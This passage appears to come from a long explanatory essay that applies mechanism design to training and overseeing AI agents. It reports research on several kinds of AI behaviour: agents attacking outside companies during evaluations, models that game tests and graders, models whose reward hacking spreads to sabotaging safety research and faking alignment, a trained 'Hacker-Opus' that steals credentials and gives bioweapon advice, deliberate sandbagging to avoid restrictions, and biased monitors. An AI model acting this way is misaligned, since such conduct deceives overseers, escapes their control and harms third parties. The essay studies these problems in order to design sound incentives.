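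The paper's most practical proposal is a "distortion index" for each quality, which is the weight the agent gives that quality divided by the weight the developer gives it. A developer can often calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each quality, so she could estimate the index before releasing an agent. For example, if raters prefer pleasing answers to accurate ones, the index for user satisfaction will be high, which predicts that the agent will flatter users.

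Only the quality with the highest index is certain to get too much effort. Wang and Huang state that the agent puts too much effort into any quality with an index above 1, but such a quality can get too little when another has a much higher index. Suppose three equally important qualities have indices of 1.5, 3 and 0.5. With square-root returns, effort is proportional to the square of the index, so the quality with an index of 1.5 gets 2.25/11.5, or about 20%, of the effort, while the developer would have given it a third.

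Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will not only neglect unmeasured qualities but also spend effort making their work harder to grade. They acknowledge that they have not proved this. They have not tested their predictions on real agents either, though they propose giving the same model more tools and checking whether the unmeasured qualities of its work decline.

### Credit for stopping

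Graders can also go wrong by leaving an agent no honest way to earn credit. Rogero recounts that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that the grader gave credit only for a correct answer, not for stopping, and that the agents could expect to lose at most that credit if caught breaking the rules.

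Suppose an agent can't solve a task honestly, but an unauthorised attempt is sure to produce the answer. The agent earns 1 if the attempt goes unnoticed and 0 if it stops instead. The developer catches the attempt with probability 0.2, in which case the agent loses the credit and receives a penalty *F*. The expected reward from the attempt is therefore 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × *F*. With no penalty, this is 0.8. A penalty of 4 reduces it to 0, so stopping is the better choice only if the penalty is above 4.

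If the agent instead earns 0.5 for stopping and reporting that it could not solve the task, the attempt is worth making only when 0.8 − 0.2 × *F* is more than 0.5. Any fine above 1.5 is then enough to deter it, and better detection lowers the required fine further.

| Credit for stopping | Fine needed if the developer catches 20% of attempts | Fine needed if she catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 4 | Above 1 |
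| 0.5 | Above 1.5 | Any fine |

If an agent caught reward hacking loses only its credit for the task, it has little reason not to try. The FCC's C-block bidders were in a similar position because they could default at little cost.

Large fines reduce an honest agent's expected reward if the developer sometimes accuses it wrongly. Suppose she wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions. With a fine of 4, an honest agent that is certain to solve its task expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75. With a fine of 1.5, it expects about 0.88. Credit for stopping lets the developer use the smaller fine, but it also encourages agents to give up too soon. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a task honestly expects 0.4 from trying, so it would rather stop and take 0.5. To set the credit, the developer therefore needs some idea of how many tasks are impossible and how much she values attempts at the difficult ones.

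All these calculations assume that a fine influences an agent as money influences a bidder.

### Acemoglu's case for narrower tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) draws a broader lesson from the July incident in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*. He argues that AI companies are producing a "distorted intelligence" by training general models to do well on imperfect measures such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark scores. Each round of training adjusts the whole model, so a habit learned from one measure may affect its other work. He recommends confining models to clearly defined fields, such as legal work, and using simpler measures that are harder to game.

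Narrower tasks do have advantages. An agent with fewer tools has fewer ways to combine them, so a developer can check more of what it does. A bad habit also has fewer places to spread if the model works in only one field.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a different argument for limits. They study agents with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Specifying a safe objective would require an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Random changes would probably do little harm, because it takes skill even to get a change accepted. Limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can therefore avoid catastrophe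 and still produce useful work. Acemoglu also supports limits, but he sees no compelling evidence that the problem is models being too advanced.

The history of reward hacking gives reasons to doubt that narrow tasks and simple measures are enough to prevent it. The boat-racing agent hacked its reward even though it played only one game and had a very simple measure. Rogero also cites a system that learned to detect pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. It performed much worse on unfamiliar scans. Much of the evidence that models hack comes from coding, which is a well-defined field with a simple measure, whether the tests pass.

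Simple measures can also be easier to game. They usually cover fewer qualities, and Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts that agents will neglect the ones left out. The clinic's checklist, for example, was simple but easy to game, and a penalty for length would make it harder to game but more complicated.

Acemoglu presents his account of how narrow training distorts a whole model as a suspicion, and says the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. Gray Swan's results suggest that generality alone does not explain the problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are both general models but hack at very different rates. Comparing a specialised model with a general one trained on the same graders would test his proposal more directly.

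## Whether a training reward works like a payment

A fine can deter a bidder because she already wants money. The auction's rules affect only how she pursues it, whereas reinforcement learning changes the agent itself. The philosopher de Font Reaulx distinguishes a reward's role as a signal that updates an agent from its role as something the agent tries to obtain. A payment plays the second role. A training reward always updates the agent, and researchers disagree about how often the agent also tries to obtain it.

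### What a score does to an agent

Suppose the clinic's agent either writes a good summary, which scores 0.7, or copies out the letter, which scores 1.0. A person paid according to the score would start copying as soon as she understood the grader. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an attempt that beats the agent's average score becomes more likely, in proportion to the difference. If the agent copies with probability *p*, the average push towards copying is proportional to 0.3 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where 0.3 is the gap between the two scores. The push is about 25 times as strong when the agent copies half the letters as when it copies one in a hundred. If the agent never copies, there is no push, however high copying would score.

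Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent need not care about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) accepts his basic point that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts litter in a bin. While the robot tidies, its computations concern litter and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it hasn't been trained to act in order to get the button pressed. If its goal is now clean rooms, pressing the button itself would only make it a worse cleaner. Turner also denies that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main goal.

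Critics think Turner went too far. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of his argument, cites a reply by the writer Gwern that many reinforcement learning algorithms do produce agents that aim at reward. A participant in the discussion adds that this can happen even with the algorithms Turner had in mind, because training can produce a model that does its own learning within a task. Another difficulty is that language models have read about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they may reason about the grader early on, and training can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner accepted this in 2025 and said the question was empirical.

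### Testing whether a model seeks reward

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same way as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated these goals by changing what a model believed about the grader and the developers. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

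The researchers applied this test to two snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during training that aimed at ability and included no safety training.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers also tested versions of a different model, gpt-oss-120b, that had already learned to reward hack, and these followed the grader's preferences much more closely than the original model did. The trend in o3 was stronger on some tests than on others, and released models go through safety training that these snapshots had not had. But OpenAI also found that as this kind of training went on, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they would be graded. A reward may therefore start as only a training signal and become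 something the model pursues.

### How reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic's researchers told a model about several hacks, such as ending a program before any test can run, either in its prompt or through further training on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, where the hacks worked. Finally, they gave the model tests unrelated to passing coding tasks.

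Besides using the hacks it had learned, the model cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, giving the model varied safety training, and adding a line to the training prompts saying that hacking was acceptable. The third is called inoculation prompting, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had tested it a month earlier on models that learn by imitating examples. Models trained with such a line still hacked, but their misbehaviour did not spread. Strictly telling a model not to hack had the opposite effect, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The article also reports that Anthropic now uses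 wording that permits hacking as a backstop when it trains Claude.

A model of payments does not predict that rewarding hacks would lead to sabotage, or that permitting the hacks would reduce it. In the theory of Bergemann and colleagues, an agent's payoff from an action is its own preference for that action plus the reward attached to it. Rewarding hacks raises the payoff from hacking on coding tasks, but it gives the agent no reason to sabotage safety research, just as a bonus for test scores gives a teacher no reason to steal from the school. Permission should not matter much either, since a hack earns the same score with or without it. An economist might expect permission to increase hacking by removing the fear of punishment, but not to reduce sabotage. Anthropic's training had changed the agent's own preferences, which the theory holds fixed.

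The usual explanation is that reward shapes the model by strengthening whatever in it produced the hack. If nobody has allowed hacking, that includes a readiness to cheat, which is associated in human writing with other kinds of bad conduct. If the prompt allows hacking, the model is following instructions when it hacks, and training strengthens that tendency instead.

### Replications and later work

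Other researchers have had mixed success in reproducing these results. Golechha and colleagues, at AISI, used models that anyone can download. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two models on a wider variety of hackable coding tasks, without telling them about any hacks beforehand. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a model could pass only by cheating.

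| Study | Models | Did misbehaviour spread? | Effect of permission wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Four Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models | Inconsistently | Unclear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Hardly at all | Not tested |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Prevented the spread |

In the AISI study, one small model framed a human colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials in one test, but misbehaved in less than 6% of trials in the other tests. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that these low rates and the wide margins of error made their results on permission wording hard to interpret.

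Yudelson and Ivanov's results are harder to reconcile with the shaping explanation. Both of their models learned to hack persistently, and one replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both scored about as well on Anthropic's tests as before. Yudelson and Ivanov then added a prompt that called hacking "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable", which, on the shaping explanation, should have made hacking spread more into other bad behavior. Hacking fell briefly and recovered, and nothing else changed. They suspect that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition, perhaps because the tasks were nearly all software engineering.

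Jose and Stastny found that the effect of permission depends on how a model receives it. Besides testing the prompt, they trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents or a permission prompt. A model's stated beliefs about a rule may therefore be a poor guide to how training under that rule will affect it.

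Permission wording may also hide some misbehaviour instead of preventing it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models trained with a line hinting at a loophole hacked nearly every time, and almost stopped once the researchers removed the line. That drop is reassuring only if nothing similar to the line appears in real use. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts resembling the permission could bring the misbehaviour back, even when those prompts meant the opposite. The models in that study learned from examples rather than rewards, and the effect was weaker when the examples came from the model itself, as they do in reinforcement learning.

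The largest of these experiments produced behaviour that a payment model describes fairly well. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's own environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving. The version it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack. Shaping seems to explain how Hacker-Opus came to pursue reward, after which it misbehaved when it had an incentive to.

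### Why an auctioneer needs no theory of the brain

Bergemann and colleagues defend the economic approach by noting that an auctioneer can raise revenue without understanding how the human brain makes choices. A theory of incentives depends on behaviour following a pattern, not on what produces the pattern. They suggest three things that an AI system's "preferences" might be.

On the literal reading, preferences are whatever training has reinforced. This allows for Turner's robot, whose preference would be for clean rooms.

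On the metaphorical reading, an economist can describe a system as if it were maximising something, as long as its choices are consistent enough. This implies nothing about what is inside the system. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and others, in which GPT's choices about how to divide a budget often passed the standard tests of consistency. They also cite a 2025 study by Mazeika and others, in which models chose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models' choices were more often transitive, meaning that if they chose A over B and B over C, they also chose A over C.

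On the normative reading, consistent preferences are a standard that competition will push AI systems towards. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. A trader can sell it three swaps that leave it $3 poorer and holding what it started with, so agents like this would not last long in a market.

The economic approach does not require agents to understand their incentives. If developers retrain models whose misconduct they detect, the misconduct that survives will be the kind they fail to detect, whether or not any model planned this. Ünver's genetic algorithms learned to exploit the London matching rule without any understanding of hospitals. If a grader rewards copying and the agent sometimes tries it, training will eventually produce an agent that copies, and a designer who treats the score as a payment will predict this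 correctly.

The evidence that language models have stable preferences is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite work that questions whether they do, and Bergemann and colleagues accept that measured preferences can vary with the prompt. A theory can allow for this variation by treating each prompt separately. The spread of misbehaviour is a more serious problem for the comparison with an auctioneer, because an auction's rules do not change what bidders want. If some rules led bidders to steal and others did not, an auctioneer would need at least some theory of the brain.

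### How AI agents differ from human participants

Developers can set scores as high as they like without spending money, while market designers must fund every payment. Bergemann and colleagues use this freedom to design rewards that outweigh any preference an agent might have. That freedom is less useful when the training method rescales the scores. GRPO, the method Jose and Stastny used, compares several attempts at the same task. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose three attempts score 1 and a fourth, caught cheating, scores −1. The adjusted scores are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. If the fourth scores −1,000 instead, the adjusted scores are the same.

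Models in training also cannot refuse to take part, which gives their developers options that market designers lack. In Myerson's example, the mediator could have kept every worthwhile trade by charging $15 to anyone who reported a value that made them reluctant to trade, and giving the money to the other side. Without the fee, a seller whose true value is $0 gains $15 on average by lying about it, so the fee would cancel the gain. But an honest seller whose value is $80 would lose $2.50 on average and stay away. A developer need not worry about a model staying away, but she does lose a useful warning. Doctors and hospitals deserted bad clearinghouses, whereas a model goes on working under a bad grader. A capable model might also opt out in effect by sandbagging, or deliberately withholding effort.

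Being able to run the same agent many times mostly helps the designer. Boston's officials could not ask a family to apply again with no memory of the first attempt, but Højmark and colleagues could run each version of a model about 300 times and change only what it believed about the grader. Some models, however, recognised such tests and chose what they thought the testers wanted to see. Repetition in training also gives an agent more chances to find hacks. A hack that it finds by chance once in 10,000 attempts will turn up about 100 times in a million, and each time the reward makes the agent more likely to use it again.

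Developers can partly inspect how an agent works by reading its written reasoning or measuring activity inside its network, which no auctioneer could do to a bidder. But in some of AISI's training runs, models wrote out an honest attempt at a solution and then hacked anyway. In its assessment of a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

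Copies of a model use the same strategies, which weakens any rule that relies on participants acting independently. Strategy-proofness in the large, for instance, treats other participants' reports as independent draws. But in a uniform-price auction, a thousand copies of one model may all reduce their bids for the same reason, much as a single large bidder would, without communicating. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents might also read one another's code and make their cooperation depend on what they find, which people cannot do. The similarity between copies also helps developers, because a weakness found in one copy is probably present in all of them, and the same repair will probably work for all of them.

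Each new version of a model is a new participant. The FCC faced many of the same companies from one auction to the next, so what it learned about them remained useful. What a developer learns about a model can become outdated much sooner, as it did between the two snapshots of o3 from a single training run. A new version has no memory of the loopholes its predecessor found, although its training data may describe them.

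### Training and deployment

During training, a developer needs to know which behaviour a reward will strengthen and in what context. Checking that honesty earns the most points is not enough, because training with two different prompts can produce different agents even when the scores are identical.

Once a model is deployed, a score no longer changes it. Suppose a company tells an agent that it will lose four points for unauthorised access. The threat might deter Hacker-Opus, but not an agent that does not care about points. That agent might still obey the rule because its training made it follow instructions. The company could stop both agents by withholding the password.

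Ordinary mechanism design applies better here, because the agent's preferences, like a bidder's, are settled before it encounters the rules. GPT-5 and other recent models bid almost exactly their true values in a second-price auction after only reading how it worked. But the rules can still affect the preferences of later models, because developers can train the next version on records of a model's work. The next version can then learn a hack that succeeded in deployment.

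## Getting honest reports from AI agents and from the people who rate them

AI training relies on reports from people as well as from agents. Raters tell the developer which answers they prefer, and a model fitted to their choices often supplies the reward. An agent's test score, or its review of another agent's work, is also in effect a report when it affects what happens next. Raters and agents may both gain by misreporting, as families did under Boston's old school-assignment rule.

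### Raters who exaggerate

Suppose three people rate how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, from 0 to 10, and the developer trains it to match the average. Their honest answers are 2, 4 and 6, which average 4. If the third rater says 10 instead, the average rises to 5.33, closer to the 6 she wants. If the developer used the median, she would not gain by exaggerating, because the median is 4 whether she says 6 or 10. She could change the median only by answering below 4, which would move it further from 6.

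Developers more often ask raters to choose between two answers, and then fit a score to each answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a finding that this method can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Suppose five raters compare every pair of three styles. Three of them rank brief answers first, then detailed, then humorous. The other two rank detailed answers first, then brief, then humorous. If everyone reports honestly, brief wins eight comparisons, detailed seven and humorous none. But the two who like detail best can make it come first by falsely claiming to prefer humour to brevity, because brief then wins only six comparisons while detailed still wins seven.

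*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods designed for raters with different tastes have the same weakness. In one example, two raters each value answer A at 1/2, while answer B is worth 3/4 to the first and nothing to the second. A has the higher total, so training should favour it. If the first rater pretends that A is worth nothing to her, the reported totals become 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B, and training favours B. She gains 1/4 and the other rater loses 1/2. In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

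### What strategy-proof feedback costs

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits what a developer can do about this. If a voting rule involves no randomness, lets voters rank the options in any order, and can select any of three or more options, it is strategy-proof only if one particular voter always gets her favourite.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to prove that, with *k* raters, a strategy-proof training method can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit. Suppose each of four raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, and all four have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. The second choice gives a total benefit of 3.96. A rule that follows one rater gives a total of 1, even if it picks the rater by lottery. This is a worst case, and following one rater loses little of the possible benefit when raters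 mostly agree.

A developer can do better if she knows something about the raters' preferences. The median worked for the cautious chatbot because each rater had one ideal level and liked other levels less the further they were from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to answers with several features, such as length and caution. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under a pessimistic reading of the estimates. A rater may still gain a little by misreporting, because the estimates come from a limited number of comparisons. The bound on her gain shrinks with the square root of that number, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

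The proof assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently, so the guarantee does not apply if, for example, more detailed answers are always longer. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test how often real raters would try to manipulate a model or how well the method would stop them.

### Raters who want influence or pay

Many raters care about their pay or reputation but not about how the model turns out. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) compares them to weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain more influence over a combined forecast. The paper studies platforms that ask people factual questions, such as whether a road is congested, and later give more weight to those who were right.

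A badly chosen weighting rule encourages exaggeration. Suppose a rater gets a weight of 1 if her stated probability of congestion is within 20 percentage points of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 50 points, and 0 otherwise. The outcome counts as 100% if the road is congested and 0% if it is clear. If she thinks the chance of congestion is 60% and says so, she gets 0.5 when the road is congested and 0 when it is clear, for an expected weight of 0.3. If she says 80% instead, she gets 1 when the road is congested and still gets 0 when it is clear, so her expected weight is 0.6.

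Proper scoring rules remove this temptation. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a person gets the best expected score only by stating the probability she believes. Squared error is strictly proper. If a rater thinks an outcome is 60% likely, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 if she says 60%, 0.28 if she says 80%, and 0.40 if she says 100%. Hao and Duan therefore reduce each rater's weight in proportion to her squared error. They prove that honesty maximises a rater's expected weight, and that over time the platform does about as well as if it had known from the start which rater was most accurate. In their fine-tuning experiments, the method did better than older ways of weighting raters.

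The method works only if someone eventually finds out the truth. Road sensors can provide it for traffic, but no sensor can measure how cautious a chatbot should be. Some older methods avoid this requirement by estimating the truth from the raters' own answers, but a rater can then increase her weight by siding with the majority. On factual questions, the median gives no extra weight to a lone expert who is always right, so it is better suited to differences of taste.

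Scoring rules apply to models as well as to people, and a developer can unintentionally remove a rule's incentive for honest reporting. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses the common practice of penalising some errors more than others in training. Suppose a hospital trains a model to estimate the chance of an illness and, using a standard scoring rule, penalises missed cases four times as heavily as false alarms. If the model estimates a 20% chance, it gets its best expected score by reporting 50%. The hospital could instead train with equal penalties and treat anyone whose estimated risk is at least 20%. It would make the same decisions and still have the model's actual estimate for other uses.

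### Agents that both report and act

Bergemann and colleagues include an agent's abilities in their definition of its type. For them, a report is anything the agent does before deployment that affects how the designer treats it, such as taking a test or asking for permission. The designer responds with rewards or restrictions, and then the agent acts.

She needs both honesty and obedience, and checking them separately is not enough. The table gives an invented example of an agent's payoffs.

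| | Follows instructions | Breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Shows its full ability and gets close supervision | 5 | 2 |
| Hides its ability and gets light supervision | 3 | 8 |

An agent may gain nothing by only hiding its ability or only disobeying its instructions, but still gain by doing both. The designer therefore has to set rewards so that the agent does at least as well by being honest and obedient as by any combination of misreporting its ability and disobeying.

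Bergemann and colleagues proved their results for simple models, most of which have an agent whose preferred action exceeds the right one by a fixed amount, called its bias. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested how eight language models behave with a similar conflict of interest. Each language model was given a number and advised a listener, but its goal was to get the listener to choose a higher number. In theory, such an adviser should name only a range, because the listener will discount a precise claim. The language models instead reported the true number plus their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it to get the true number.

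When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory calls for, the reasoning models could work them out, and the strongest did so in 84% to 99% of its messages. The other models never did. But using the ranges left the adviser worse off in 29 of 32 conditions, so the experiment does not show what the models would do if vagueness helped the adviser.

### Sandbagging

An agent that sandbags misreports its ability. Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which AI models scored low on purpose after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining to remove the ability. They also model the problem mathematically and show when a designer can prevent it.

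Suppose an agent orders supplies for a laboratory. The amount needed is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the agent always wants to spend a fixed amount more than that. The designer cannot see what is needed, but she can cap each order. A tight cap limits overspending but blocks some necessary purchases. A capable agent can handle any order. If the harm from an error grows with the square of its size, the best cap for this agent is $100 minus the extra amount it wants to spend. A weak agent can handle orders only up to $70.

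| | Overspending, weak agent | Overspending, capable agent | Best limit, weak agent | Best limit, capable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable agents are less biased | $40 | $10 | $60 | $90 |
| More capable agents are more biased | $10 | $40 | $70 | $60 |

In the first case, the designer can test the agent and set its cap based on the score. The capable agent has no reason to underperform on purpose, since a low score would reduce its cap from $90 to $60, and the weak agent cannot fake a high score. The designer does as well as if she had known each agent's type, so the test screens out misalignment even though it measures only ability.

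In the second case, a capable agent that sandbags raises its limit from $60 to $70. To prevent this, the designer must give the capable agent at least as high a limit as the weak one. If the two types are equally likely, her best option is to cap every order at $70, which she could have done without a test.

The second case resembles the safety policies of the leading AI companies, which require stricter safeguards for models that score higher on tests of dangerous abilities. An agent that dislikes restrictions and understands such a policy has a reason to do badly on the tests. A company can't use the result to work out which case it is in, because the designer in the theoretical model already knows how bias varies with ability, and nobody has measured this for real AI models.

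### Correcting a bias

If the designer knows an agent's bias, she can cancel it with a reward. For example, with spending measured in hundreds of dollars, an agent with a bias of 0.3 orders 0.8 when the need is 0.5. Its payoff is minus the square of the order's distance from 0.8. If the designer adds a reward of −0.6 times the order, ordering 0.8 gives the agent −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48, while ordering 0.5 gives it −(0.3)² − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.39, the most it can get. The same reward works for any need because it always lowers the order by 0.3. In general, an agent with bias *b* needs a reward of −2*b* times its action.

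The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the bias. If the agent's bias is really 0.1, the same reward makes it order 0.3, and the laboratory runs short. Bergemann and colleagues consider having a weaker AI model estimate the bias, for example by reading the agent's reasoning. But the monitor may have its own bias. If that bias favors orders that are 0.1 too high, the monitor can set the reward at −0.4 times the order, and the agent will order 0.6.

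They prove that the designer can prevent this by letting the monitor choose only from a prepared list of rewards, one for each possible bias. Each reward allows the agent a few extreme orders, which it will choose only if the monitor has misstated its bias. For example, if the monitor reports a bias of 0.2 when the truth is 0.3, the agent orders what the monitor wants when the need is below 0.9, but orders 1.8 when the need is higher. The monitor then loses 0.056 on average, compared with 0.01 if it is honest. The scheme could be dangerous in practice, because an honest mistake by the monitor would trigger the same extreme orders as a lie.

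### Peer scoring

Often nobody can check an agent's report, but the developer can compare it with another agent's. Suppose two agents review each program a company writes. Half the programs have a flaw, and in each case exactly one agent sees it. Neither agent sees a flaw in a sound program. If the developer rewards the agents for agreeing, an agent that sees a flaw would do best to keep quiet, because it knows that the other has not seen it.

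Peer scoring can instead reward each agent for how well its report predicts the other's. An agent that sees a flaw should be certain that the other sees none, while an agent that sees no flaw should think there is a two-thirds chance that the other sees none. The designer treats each report as the corresponding prediction and scores that prediction with a proper scoring rule. Bergemann and colleagues work out the scores for an equivalent problem.

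| The agent reports | Score if the other reports no flaw | Score if the other reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| A flaw | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that sees a flaw scores 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. An agent that sees no flaw expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from honesty and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from inventing one. Honesty scores 2/9 more in both cases. If an agent also has a private reason to lie, the designer can multiply all the scores until the gain from honesty outweighs that reason, provided the training method does not scale them back down. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can use such scores to obtain any behaviour the agents are capable of, as long as different types of agent hold different beliefs about each other.

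The agents can still score higher by both always reporting no flaw (7/9 each) than by both being honest (2/3 on average). Either agent could gain by deviating alone, but two copies of one model may make the same choice and so both keep reporting no flaw. There is also an equilibrium in which one agent always reports a flaw and the other never does. The company then learns nothing from the reports, but neither agent can gain by changing its own.

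The scores also depend on what the agents believe. Suppose an agent thinks that only one program in ten has a flaw. When it sees no flaw, it thinks there is about a 95% chance that the other agent sees none either. It then expects a score of 0.74 for reporting honestly and 0.89 for inventing a flaw, so a rule meant to secure honesty rewards lying. Under the Wilson doctrine, designers should avoid this kind of dependence on beliefs. Bergemann and colleagues call their result a benchmark and say that designers will also want mechanisms that depend less on such details.

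Bergemann and colleagues summarise experiments in which a version of peer scoring worked. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had another model, acting as an expert, estimate how likely one agent's answer was given the other's, so they did not have to assume that they knew the agents' beliefs. They then took a model that earlier training had made deceptive and trained it on pairs of answers ranked by peer score. It recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. The scores worked better when the agents were larger relative to the expert, which is encouraging for developers who have to supervise models more capable than their graders.

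### Coupled rewards and auditors

Competition between agents can also expose their biases. In another of Bergemann and colleagues' models, the designer knows that two agents have opposite biases but not how large they are. Suppose the biases are 0.3 and −0.3 and the need is 0.5, so the agents would order 0.8 and 0.2. The designer makes each agent's reward depend on the gap between their orders. With one choice of rewards, they order 0.53 and 0.47 in equilibrium. The gap of 0.06 is a tenth of the difference between their biases, so it reveals both biases, and the rewards correct each agent based on it. By adjusting the rewards, the designer can bring both orders as close to 0.5 as she likes.

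The proof requires her to know how the biases are related. If both agents are copies of a model with a bias of 0.3, there is no gap, so the rewards correct nothing and both order 0.8. Bergemann and colleagues leave the more general case open.

The computer scientist Elad Hazan and co-authors give the agents different jobs in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026). A solver attempts or declines a task, and an auditor accepts the solution or flags it as wrong. A separate program searches for the rewards and penalties that produce the best results from the pair.

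The solver's and the auditor's rewards have to fit together. Suppose an auditor gains 5 points for flagging a wrong solution and loses 1 for flagging a correct one. To maximize its points, it should flag a solution only if the chance of an error is above one in six. If the solver's error rate is usually lower than that, the auditor will accept everything, and the solver can then submit some guesses without being caught. Hazan and co-authors tested their method on coding agents, and the best version produced about 32% fewer made-up solutions than the strongest alternative.

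### Debate training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most direct test of whether competition reduces reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on math competition problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge did not change during training and did not see the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

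In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was right, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge voted. If the solution received 75% of the votes, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. These rewards always add up to 1, so the solver and critic cannot both gain by colluding, which agents can sometimes do under peer scoring.

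| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. It also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, whereas with the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. This stability matters more than the narrower gap, because a developer who has no correct answers to check against cannot tell when to stop training.

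Without a critic, the model learned to hack the judge by inserting comments in its solutions that imitated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model did not develop these tricks in the main debate runs.

Debate did not make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on winning votes against them, and it learned to quibble. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will hack the judge unless the rules restrict it, and they limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented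 quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, but the solver used its reply partly for bold type and accusations.

Incentives could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training still brought its accuracy to about the same peak as without that instruction. This is a mild test, because a prompt is easier to overcome than a goal learned in earlier training.
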